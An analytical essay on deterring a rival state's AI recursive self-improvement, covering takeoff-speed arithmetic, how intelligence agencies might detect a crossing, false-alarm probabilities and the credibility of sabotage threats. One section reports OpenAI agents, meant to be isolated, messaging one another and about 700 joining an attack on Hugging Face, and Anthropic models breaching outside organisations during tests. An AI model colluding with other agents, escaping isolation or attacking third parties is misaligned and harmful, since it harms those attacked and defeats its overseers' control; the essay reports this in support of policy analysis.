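| Second | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Third | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Fifth | 0.75 | 6.9 |
| All five | about 8 | about 24 |

Eth and Davidson instead simplify by assuming that doubling the research effort doubles the pace of progress, which makes β equal to 1/r. The same five doublings then take about 10 months at r = 1.5 and about 30 at r = 0.7. Their assumption is more natural at r = 1.5, where a β of 1 would mean that doubling the effort nearly tripled the pace. The choice between the two assumptions matters much less than the value of r.

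The starting speed matters as much as r in the early months. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, every figure in the table would shrink by two-thirds, so five doublings at r = 1.5 would take about three months.

Doubling every three months may not be much faster than the present pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve, which range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Those rates imply a doubling every seven or eight months at the low end and every three and a half months at the high end.

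### What a rival could do in that time

A rival has to detect the recursion, confirm it, decide what to do and act. Suppose detection takes three months and each of the other steps takes one.

When the response arrives after six months, the developer's software will be five or six times as good as at the start if r is 1.5, and about three and a half times as good if r is 0.7. The rival could hardly tell these apart from outside, so waiting would do little to help it learn which kind of recursion it faced. After a year, the software would be eight or nine times as good as at the start with the slower recursion. With the faster one, it would be almost 200 times as good on Eth and Davidson's assumption, and with β at 1 the formula would already have reached infinity.

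Real progress would not become infinite, because r would fall towards zero as software approached the limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do. Nobody knows where that limit is, but Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect it to be only slightly above the level of the first AIs able to automate research.

The time the rival has also depends on how many doublings make a lead decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined a decade of AI progress in one year. At one doubling every six months, a decade of software progress is 20 doublings. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes three months, all 20 take 10 to 14 months, and the last 15 take only two to four. If r is 0.7, 20 doublings on the same chips would take at least about 70 years. Their scenario therefore requires an r well above 1, unless the developer also adds a great many chips.

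### Estimates of r and the dispute over computing power

The best estimates of r come from the years when people did the research. Epoch AI compared efficiency gains in image-recognition systems with growth in the number of researchers and got a central value of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central values for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AIs need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Language models matter most for a recursion, but Eth and Davidson could cite only a preliminary internal analysis of them, which suggested a value at least as high as that for image recognition.

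Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. They raised r to between 1 and 4, because efficiency measures miss new capabilities and the gains from better tools around a model. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast. By their formula, if the first doubling took three months, five doublings would take a little over 8 months at r = 2 and nearly 8 years at r = 0.5.

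The downward adjustment reflects the main dispute in the field, over whether research needs ever more computing power to keep going. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10 per cent of its 2024 research computing on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If experiments are that important, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

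Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a ceiling set by training compute. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would stop making progress at that ceiling, however clever its AIs were.

Eth and Davidson reply that with better software each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more experiments. AIs could also choose experiments more carefully, stop failing experiments early and rely on small tests. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

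They answer the worry about long training runs in a similar way. A developer whose training became 30 times more efficient could cut its next run to a third of the length and still use ten times as much effective computing power. They expect long training runs to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. These are reasonable arguments about what a developer could try, but they don't show how much of the gain it would keep. The one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite on whether researchers can substitute for experimental computing power was inconclusive.

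Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists whose lead author works at METR, also tried to measure whether AI already speeds up its own development enough to sustain an acceleration. They multiply three numbers:

- the return to research, which plays the same part as r
- how much research effort rises with each gain in AI capability
- how much capability rises as software improves

An acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1: the return to research, the capability gained from more efficient software, and the research productivity gained from more capability. One estimate sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, which rises about 0.065 points for each 1 per cent gain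 in software efficiency. On these figures, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent for the acceleration to sustain itself.

Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in their productivity, which is about 9 per cent a point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

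This is the most careful evidence so far that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, but it depends heavily on the assumed return to research. If the return were 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range, the threshold would fall below 8 per cent and the 9 per cent estimate would exceed it. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown that quickly without faster progress to match, the return is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues say that the productivity gain per point is probably rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

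The estimate also gives little information about what would happen after full automation. In 2026 people still directed most AI research and did some of it themselves, so better AI increased only part of the research effort. Eth and Davidson's model begins when AIs do all of it. A feedback loop that is weak while people supervise the research could therefore become strong once they stop.

The overall pace of AI progress is a poor guide to how much time a crossing would leave. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and concludes that a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast without self-amplification. A government that watched only how quickly new models improved could miss the start of a recursion, or mistake progress driven by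 heavy spending on chips for one.

A recursion might also speed up some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term, with AIs rapidly improving at work that is easy to check, such as making algorithms more efficient, while skills that are harder to check lag behind. The gains could also run out. Suppose that training depends equally on two processes and AIs make one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls only to 55 per cent of what it was, and even making that process free would only halve the total. A narrow acceleration would worry a rival if it included cyberattack, where results are also easy to check, but it would be less likely to bring a general military lead.

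Forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different events. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of prediction) gave the same outcome an 8 per cent chance. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The METR and Clark forecasts could both be right because, as IFP notes, full automation might do no more than keep the current trend going.

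### The too-fast or too-slow dilemma

Delaney notes that if takeoff is too fast, the rival may not respond in time, but if it is too slow, the leader may never get a decisive lead and the rival would have little to prevent. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A large breakthrough could still catch China unawares, but he thinks this would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

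In one scenario in the model, a rival begins its own recursion six months after the leader, with the same chips and the same starting point. If r is 1.5, the leader's software is 12 to 19 times better than the rival's by the time the leader completes five doublings. If r is 0.7, the lead is about 3.5 times when the rival starts and shrinks to less than double by the time the leader completes five doublings. If r is exactly 1, the lead stays fourfold.

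When r is below 1, the red line would guard against an unlikely monopoly. Loss of control would still be a concern, since even a slowing recursion could produce AIs that nobody could supervise.

When r is well above 1, "months to years" overstates how much time a rival would have. Most of the change comes at the end, so a recursion that takes a year in total may leave a rival that detects it in the ninth month with only weeks to act. Steady progress in the past offers limited reassurance, because the explosion Eth and Davidson describe comes from ordinary improvements that feed back into research and needs no sudden breakthrough.

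A government would have to choose its line before learning which case it faced. If it thought the fast case at all likely, it would want a line that left enough time for that case, and would accept that the line might turn out to be stricter than necessary.

### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis proposes moving the line back to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. He acknowledges that the threat would then hold off advanced AI altogether, not just its dangerous stage. Hendrycks and Khoja keep recursion as their main line, but say that if it proves too close to superintelligence, the inspections and other transparency measures they propose could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins.

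A limit on concentrated computing power could add a good deal of time. If it held each developer to a tenth of the chips it would otherwise use, and research speed were proportional to computing power, the first doubling would take 30 months instead of three. If research speed rose only with the square root of computing power, the first doubling would take nine or ten months, and five doublings at r = 1.5 would take more than two years. Either would leave time for the six-month response. The limit would help least if AIs could make progress by thinking rather than by running experiments on chips, and a recursion would also be fastest in that case.

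Limits on large training runs are easier to state but cover less. If most research computing goes to experiments, a developer could run automated research below the limit for months and exceed it only to train the final model. By then, its algorithms might have improved enough that a much smaller run would suffice. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues imply that, in two years, developers could stay within a fixed computation limit and train models that would take 9 to 100 times as much computation today. A recursion would shorten those two years.

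Chip production changes the most slowly. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, so a halt to new production would remove a large part of the expected growth within a year. But it would not affect chips already in use, and Eth and Davidson's scenario assumes no new chips. A limit on production might therefore have to come years before a recursion to make much difference.

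An earlier line stops more useful work. Datacentres that could run automated research also serve customers, and advanced chips are used in medicine and science as well as in AI laboratories. Abecassis acknowledges that his line would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI. IFP gives these benefits more weight and lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among them. If r turned out to be well below 1, a government that had enforced a limit on chips would have given up many of these benefits to prevent a monopoly that was never likely.

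IFP's thresholds for research automation would shift computing power to other uses instead of forbidding the automation. This would sacrifice much less than a ban, and IFP expects that AI could still improve considerably faster than it does today. But the thresholds would give rivals little warning, because a developer could probably move the same chips back to research within days.

Eth and Davidson also suggest an early limit on speed. Companies would promise not to let AI push the pace of software progress past some multiple of the recent rate, for example five times, until they had strong security and outside oversight. They meant this as a safety rule for companies, and five times would be too loose for a red line between states. If progress currently doubles every six months, the limit would allow a doubling about every five weeks. That is five doublings in six months, the time the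 rival needs to respond. A limit of twice the recent rate would stretch the same five doublings to 15 months. But a rival would need a trusted measure of the pace to enforce the limit, and as of August 2026 Anthropic's and Epoch AI's tests still gave conflicting results on whether progress had sped up at all.

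## Detecting a crossing from outside

The six-month response to a recursion allowed three months for detecting it. A foreign government might take much longer, because it can't directly observe from outside whether people or AIs are running the research. It could also mistake ordinary work for a recursion.

### What a rival could see

A recursion might affect several things that intelligence agencies already watch, but each change could have an innocent cause.

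| Sign | What a recursion might change | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | New datacentres with more power and cooling | Growing demand from customers |
| Power use | Heavy use at all hours | A long training run, or customers in many time zones |
| Chip purchases | Large orders or stockpiling | A national cloud service, or fear of export controls |
| Staffing | Less hiring of researchers | Cost cutting |
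| Published results | Sudden gains, or sudden silence | A good idea, or commercial secrecy |
| Intelligence on the company | Messages in which staff discuss handing research over to AIs | Boasting, abandoned plans or planted documents |

Physical signs are the easiest to find. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would easily reveal an undeclared datacentre, which is plausible for the largest sites. But a satellite image shows a datacentre's size, and perhaps how heavily it is being used, not what it is computing.

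An AI that answers customers' questions and an AI that plans experiments both read and write text on the same chips. A long training run may be easier to recognise because it keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, but developers do training runs whether or not people direct the research. An experiment also uses the same amount of electricity whether a person or an AI designed it.

The AI researchers might also use little of a developer's computing power. If a developer has 500,000 chips and each AI researcher uses four, 10,000 researchers would occupy 8 per cent of the chips, and customer demand could easily vary by more than that between day and night. The researchers' experiments would need many more chips, but the developer would already have been running experiments.

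In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses of AI are so closely mixed that inspectors could tell them apart only by looking into a country's military and economic secrets. A recursion is even harder to identify, because supervised and unsupervised research can serve the same purpose and take place in the same company on the same machines.

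In her chapter, Sarah Kreps thinks outsiders could follow a rival's progress through published evaluations, computing "footprints" and disclosures about models. These could show whether a developer's AIs can do research alone, but not whether the developer lets them.

Staffing and publications are weaker evidence. A developer that removed its researchers from the work could keep them on the payroll. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. A similar halt in publication would be less telling today, because AI companies often withhold results for commercial reasons.

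The only direct evidence of a crossing is inside the company. Anthropic built its index of research automation from its own work records, and a spy who obtained similar records could try to build a similar index. Stealing them may be feasible for now. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, cites a RAND finding that leading companies are years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers.

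That makes detection depend on poor security. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that a standoff based on sabotage needs security strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for governments to watch each other. A company can't choose to be vulnerable only to responsible governments, and one that improved its security for good reasons would also become harder for rival governments to monitor.

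### Arnold's observability argument

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, makes a detailed case against relying on such evidence. It appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold accepts that states would have strong reasons to stop a rival's bid for dominance, and he calls MAIM a necessary starting point. But he argues that the United States and China can't observe each other well enough to know when to act.

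If the United States saw China stockpiling advanced chips, it might sabotage what was really a national cloud-computing project. It might also miss a powerful new way of designing models and respond too late, or not at all. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to learn to tell destabilising projects from consumer services, but Arnold doubts that either country would do so accurately and in time.

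Detection is difficult partly because governments may be measuring the wrong things. Arnold thinks the proposal relies too heavily on computing power, chips and datacentres, when better algorithms, model designs and uses of data could matter as much. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. When it came out in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The case shows that chip counts can mislead, although the officials' surprise doesn't establish what the intelligence agencies knew, and DeepSeek released the model openly.

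Arnold also fears that a breakthrough could come before spies clearly understood it. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, far quicker than the months it takes in the feedback model with r at 1.5. Even at the slower pace, a government with an alarming but uncertain report would have to choose between attacking and waiting for better information. Its rival would know this and might attack first to avoid losing its own project. This spiral is less likely if striking first gains little, as may be true of sabotage.

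The number of places to watch makes detection harder. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories building frontier models, and there are others in allied countries. Some laboratories spread their work over several sites. He thinks monitoring is easier for China, because American laboratories have lax security and an open society puts more limits on counterintelligence. Chinese companies have close ties to their government and are probably harder to infiltrate, although many release their models openly. Arnold objects that the AI-assisted inspections meant for less centralised development don't exist yet and might arrive too late.

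Finally, he argues that monitoring can itself provoke a conflict. A spy who learns how far a rival has progressed may also learn how to catch up, and the rival can't tell whether the purpose was monitoring or theft. The United States and the Soviet Union tacitly tolerated some of each other's spying, but botched missions still led to dangerous moments.

Arnold expects governments to spread disinformation that makes their AI programmes look less advanced than they are. Companies often have the opposite incentive, since exaggerated claims about automation can attract investors and customers. An analyst would therefore have to allow for misleading evidence in both directions, possibly about the same laboratory.

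### Misjudgement with and without the threat

Five months before Arnold's essay, Rehman and colleagues warned that misjudgement could make MAIM unstable, and they feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their argument that each side would scrutinise the other almost to the point of paranoia because neither could tell when the critical moment had come. Mazarr himself finds it hard to imagine intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war.

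He also thinks there may be no critical moment to detect. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single advance gives one country absolute dominance. If he is right, a government that missed the start of a recursion would lose less and have less reason to act on doubtful evidence. But he accepts that leaders who disagree might act on their own belief.

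Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence, not only with MAIM. Without cooperation, a frightened government might attack on poor evidence even if nobody had proposed a red line. They see this as a reason for transparency, agreed inspections and graduated responses, all of which their proposal includes.

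This reply rebuts the claim that MAIM creates the uncertainty, but it doesn't settle whether an announced threat makes the uncertainty worse. A government with a published red line and prepared attacks might act on a report that would otherwise have led only to an argument among officials. The threat also gives a rival a new reason to hide its work. But a government that has also prepared small responses might be less likely to panic. Which effect is larger would depend on whether leaders used the small responses first.

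Kreps supports part of the reply. She argues that uncertainty about rivals' abilities and intentions causes more dangerous miscalculation than the abilities themselves. She compares the present with 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba, and concludes that faster, visible development could be safer than a long, murky race. Brundage argues in the same collection that speed leads companies to cut corners on safety. One can support more transparency without accepting Kreps's view on speed.

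Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening to respond if an inspection is refused, since it can observe a refusal. But that would punish secrecy instead of recursion, and a company might refuse just to protect ordinary trade secrets.

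Hendrycks and colleagues compare transparency about AI with the Open Skies treaty, which allowed countries to fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. Such flights could show that a country wasn't massing troops or deploying missiles, but a flight over a datacentre would not show who was directing the research inside.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival starts a recursion in a given year. If it does, intelligence agencies detect it 80 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, they raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. These assumptions are generous, given how ambiguous the signs in the table are.

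Out of 1,000 such years, 50 would include a recursion, and the agencies would catch 40 of them. The other 950 would produce 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, would be right. The agencies would judge most years correctly, but years without a recursion are so much more common that false alarms would outnumber correct ones.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. An alarm from these agencies is eight times as likely in a year with a recursion as in a year without one, so it multiplies the odds of a recursion by eight. The table applies the same evidence to different starting estimates.

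| Chance of a recursion before any alarm | Chance after an alarm | Chance after a year with no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 7 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 30 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 47 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 67 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 89 per cent | 18 per cent |

Two officials who agreed about the quality of the intelligence could therefore read the same report and disagree about whether a recursion was probable. If one had put the probability at 1 per cent before the report and the other at 20 per cent, the first should think the alarm almost certainly false, and the second should think it twice as likely to be right as wrong. Karl Mueller's argument that leaders' beliefs matter more than the real state of the technology applies here. Satellites cannot supply the starting estimate, which comes from forecasts that differ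 widely.

Whether 30 per cent is enough to act on depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that an attack always stops a real recursion, and that attacking an innocent project does as much harm as ignoring a real recursion. A government should then attack only if the alarm is more likely right than wrong, so at 30 per cent it should hold back. If ignoring a real recursion would do three times as much harm as attacking an innocent project, it should attack whenever the chance is above 25 per cent, even though at 30 per cent seven in ten of the projects it attacked would be innocent. If sabotage works only 60 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, ignoring a recursion would have to do about four times as much harm to justify attacking at 30 per cent.

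Leaders who expected a rival's recursion to end their country's independence would consider ignoring it far more than four times as harmful as a mistaken attack. Even a 7 per cent chance that a recursion was under way could then seem enough to justify attacking. The main danger in describing the stakes as total is that the more a government fears a recursion, the less evidence it will need before it attacks.

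When the chance of a crossing is 30 per cent, a government can respond in ways it can later undo, such as asking the rival for an explanation, asking to visit the site, or directing more of its own intelligence collection there. Each of these might also produce more evidence. If a second source were as reliable as the first and its errors were unrelated, its agreement would raise the chance to 77 per cent, and agreement from a third such source would raise it to 96 per cent.

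Real sources often share mistakes. A chip purchase for a cloud service, for example, could mislead both a satellite analyst and a trade analyst. If half of the first source's false alarms also deceived the second, agreement between them would raise the chance of a real recursion only to 40 per cent. Waiting for two sources would also take time that a fast recursion might not leave, and it would miss more real cases. If the sources' errors were unrelated, the agencies would confirm only 32 of the 50 recursions.

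With a starting estimate of 5 per cent, cutting false alarms improves the reliability of an alarm much more than catching more recursions does. If the agencies caught every recursion but still raised false alarms 10 per cent of the time, an alarm would be right 34 per cent of the time. If they still missed a fifth of recursions but cut false alarms to 2 per cent, it would be right 68 per cent of the time. This is the best argument for Hendrycks and Khoja's position on transparency. A rival that opened its harmless projects to outsiders would prevent many false alarms, even if a determined cheat remained just as hard to catch.

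Without such openness, false alarms would accumulate. If two countries watched each other for five years and neither started a recursion, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 65 per cent, assuming each year's errors were independent. American intelligence has made both kinds of error about Iraq. It missed most of the country's secret enrichment before 1991, and in 2003 it reported weapons that did not exist. The earlier failure probably made officials more willing to believe the later reports.

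### What developers learned late about their own agents

A developer has the logs, the staff and the power to switch its systems off, but in 2026 these were not always enough for it to know promptly what its agents were doing. OpenAI concluded in an August 2026 technical report that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its agents until 20 July.

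METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI did not know what hundreds of its agents had done together until about a week after the attack ended. A foreign agency watching the same datacentre would have had little chance of finding out sooner.

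In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The public learned of the breaches as much as three months after they happened, but the announcement date doesn't show when Anthropic first knew.

Neither case was a recursion, and the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence that outsiders could detect one. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI had traced it, but it could see the attack because its own systems were under attack. A recursion need not touch anyone else's systems until the developer puts the resulting model to use.

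These incidents also make official denials harder to rely on. A laboratory whose agents had begun directing one another's research without permission might not know that it had crossed the line. If a foreign government asked, the laboratory's managers could sincerely deny it and be wrong. That government would have to judge both the managers' honesty and how well they understood their own systems.

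### Secrecy, dispersed computing and smaller projects

Barnett and Scher, who want an international halt to dangerous AI development, think outsiders can probably see a good deal at present because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. But they caution that other countries might get almost no warning if a developer could reach a dangerous capability through a small amount of further training on an existing model.

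Automated research may also be easier to disperse than a large training run. Chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, which favours putting them close together. AI researchers could work on separate problems in separate places, as human researchers do. If the developer in the earlier example spread its 10,000 AI researchers evenly over 20 rented sites, each site would need only 2,000 chips for them. Large experiments would still be hard to split up, so dispersal would hide the researchers better than it would hide those experiments.

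The more laboratories an agency watches, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. Suppose it watches a dozen and has a 10 per cent chance each year of raising a false alarm about each one. If the errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 72 per cent. To bring that chance down to 10 per cent, the agency would have to hold the rate for each laboratory below 1 per cent. It could do that by demanding stronger evidence, but it would then miss more real recursions, especially at small laboratories that leave few signs.

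Deliberate concealment would do more damage. If hiding a recursion cut the chance of detecting it from 80 to 20 per cent, the agencies would miss 40 of the 50 in the example. A year with no alarm would give the rival almost no reassurance, because the chance of a recursion would fall only from 5 to about 4.5 per cent. Fewer than 10 per cent of alarms would be correct, because harmless projects would still trigger them.

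A country might conceal its AI projects for reasons unrelated to starting a recursion. As part of his alternative to MAIM, Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure so that nobody could disable it with a first strike. He also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere. These aims conflict if the United States and China both adopt them, because each would hide its own projects while needing to see the other's. Barnett and Scher think early agreements to avoid secret development may be critical, because without them each country may be unable to trust that the other has no hidden project.

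## Making the threat of sabotage believable without starting a war

A government that can detect a recursion gains little from its red line unless the developer believes the threat behind it. Abecassis takes his test of such a threat from Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* (2018). The deterring state needs the means and the will to carry out its threat. The loss it threatens must outweigh what its rival hopes to gain, and the rival must take losses into account, though not perfectly.

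### The deterrence sum

Let q be the chance that sabotage stops a recursion, G the prize if nobody stops it, and L the extra loss if somebody does. G and L both measure the difference from staying inside the red line. The developer's state goes ahead if

(1 − q)G > qL,

so the threat deters it only if q is above G / (G + L). If the prize is worth 10, q must be above 0.83 when the extra loss is 2, and above 0.5 when the extra loss is 10.

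The value of q depends on both the rival's capability and its will to act. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival would act and an 80 per cent chance that its sabotage would work, q is 0.64. That is enough to deter if the extra loss is 10, but not if it is 2.

In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts development or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and risk sabotage. On this view L, the extra loss from being sabotaged rather than halting, is close to zero. If L is 0.1, sabotage must have a probability of success, q, above 0.99 to deter the state, and hardly any form of sabotage is that reliable.

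The strength of this objection depends on what the red line forbids. Suppose a supervised programme inside the limit is worth 6, a successful recursion is worth 10 and a wrecked programme is worth nothing. Attempting recursion then risks 6 to gain 4, and the threat deters if q is above 0.4. Rehman and colleagues' point applies fully to a line that would hold off advanced AI altogether, as Abecassis's proposed limits on chips and datacentres would. An earlier line is easier to monitor, but the other side has less to lose by crossing it.

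A supervised programme is only worth much if the other country is also holding back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs as supporters of a race see them. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Suppose that sabotage leaves a racing state with nothing. If its rival is holding back, a state that races risks 3 to gain 1, so a probability of sabotage (q) above 0.25 deters it. If its rival is racing, it gets nothing by holding back, so only certain sabotage would remove its incentive to race.

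The two philosophers warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so the 0.25 is an illustration. The result for a racing rival is more robust, because it holds whenever a sabotaged racer ends up no worse off than a state that never raced. A government that threatens sabotage while automating its own research as fast as it can therefore weakens its own threat. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney similarly expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, and would be more willing to negotiate if China accepted limits too.

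Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the United States and China as players in a similar game. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but in a single round each does best by sabotaging the other. Repeated rounds, sudden weapons breakthroughs and the option of striking first all made the contest less stable. Cooperation became possible when Root added dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. These results depend on the payoffs he chose, so they do not show what either government would do.

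### Delay or denial

The sum so far assumes that successful sabotage ends the project. Abecassis thinks it would only slow one down, because a developer can return to the last sound version of a model and start again, and because an attack is unlikely to reach all of its hardware. If sabotage destroys only a fraction s of the prize and the developer collects the rest later, the threat deters only if

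L > G/q − sG.

The table gives the extra loss that the threat would need to impose when the prize is worth 10.

| Share of the prize that successful sabotage destroys | Sabotage certain to succeed | 80 per cent chance | 60 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Half | 5 | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| A tenth | 9 | 11.5 | 15.7 |

If a year's delay reduces the prize's value to the developer by a tenth, even sabotage that always succeeds must impose an extra loss almost as large as the prize to deter the developer. When the prize is lasting dominance, the cost of repairing a datacentre is far too small. The deterring state would have to threaten things the developer's country values outside AI. Abecassis therefore thinks that MAIM would drift from denial towards punishment, which he regards as more likely to escalate.

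The strength of the threat therefore depends largely on how much a delay would hurt the developer, which in a race depends on its lead. A one-year delay would put a developer that is six months ahead six months behind, and it might lose everything, while a developer three years ahead would still lead by two years. The threat of delay is thus strong between close competitors, who have less reason to fear each other, and weak against a developer far ahead. A recursion complicates this because a developer may be only months ahead when it begins and far ahead soon after. Sabotage in the early months could erase that lead, while the same sabotage later might do the developer little harm.

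The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that a few months of delay would achieve much even if the sabotage worked. The value of the delay, like that of yearly sabotage in the bargaining model, depends on whether the saboteur uses the time to catch up or to negotiate.

Delaney points out that sabotage can also make an AI lead less valuable without delaying development. If China tampered with an American model, or merely claimed to have done so, the United States might hesitate to use it for military work, where any decisive advantage would have to come from. But claims are easy to make, and the United States would learn to discount them if its own checks kept finding no tampering.

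### Means and will

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the means to carry out the threat do not exist, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to disrupt, and say that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These positions are compatible, because a state might be able to badly disrupt a rival's AI industry without being able to shut it down. For example, cutting off the supply of new chips would not stop a recursion running on chips already installed.

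The means of sabotage may also weaken as a recursion approaches. thezvi expects insider sabotage to become less effective as AIs do more of the work and error checking, and cyberattacks to become harder once developers make real sacrifices to defend themselves. Mazarr adds that a side that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the strike. If both are right, q is highest early on, when the evidence of a recursion is weakest.

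Whether a government would carry out its threat is less of a problem for the proposal. A leader who has promised nuclear retaliation must explain why he would carry it out once deterrence has failed, when it can only add to the destruction. Sabotaging a recursion is easier to justify, because stopping the project is the purpose of the threat. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that some threats are credible without special effort because carrying them out is simple self-interest. A threat to interfere with a rival's recursion is of this kind if the government making it believes the recursion endangers its survival.

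According to thezvi, MAIM needs common knowledge. Every major player must take superintelligence seriously, know that the others do, and expect that an attempt to build it would provoke a response that either succeeds or leads to total war. He observes that North Korea and other states built nuclear weapons because they correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop them. He sees a real threat that is not believed as a central danger. Delaney suggests that American officials might mistake a serious Chinese warning for a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

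Delaney's estimates imply a q of roughly 0.42, the product of a 70 per cent chance that China would fear a near-total loss of power and a 60 per cent chance that it would then act. Even that figure counts a six-month delay as stopping the project. A q of 0.42 would barely deter in the example where a supervised programme is worth 6, and it would fail in the example where the prize and the extra loss are both 10.

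Leaders can try to make their threats firmer with public commitments that would be politically damaging to abandon. Mueller mentions this option, but he adds that leaders like to keep room for manoeuvre, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to act on explicit threats over the past decade. Moving up the escalation ladder is another way, since a government's threat to take the next step is easier to believe once it has taken a small one. But a government that took a month over each of four steps would use up four of the eight to ten months in which the faster recursion modelled earlier completes five doublings.

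Abecassis's remaining condition is that the rival responds to costs, and he sees reasons for hope and doubt. Governments often dislike risk. If a government counted losses twice as heavily as gains, an extra loss of 2 would weigh as much as 4, and the q needed to deter it would fall from 0.83 to 0.71. But fear can make governments harder to deter. Mueller recalls that Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel much the same.

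### Deterring research instead of an attack

In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), Erica Lonergan, who teaches international affairs at Columbia University, argues that states can more plausibly deter particular uses of military AI than its development. She reasons that a state can hardly make a clear threat about a capability it cannot yet describe, and that if everyone agrees the capability would bring an enormous advantage, no available threat may be large enough. Deterring development, she adds, also requires assuming that a state either has the capability or does not, and that a state that develops it will succeed in using it militarily.

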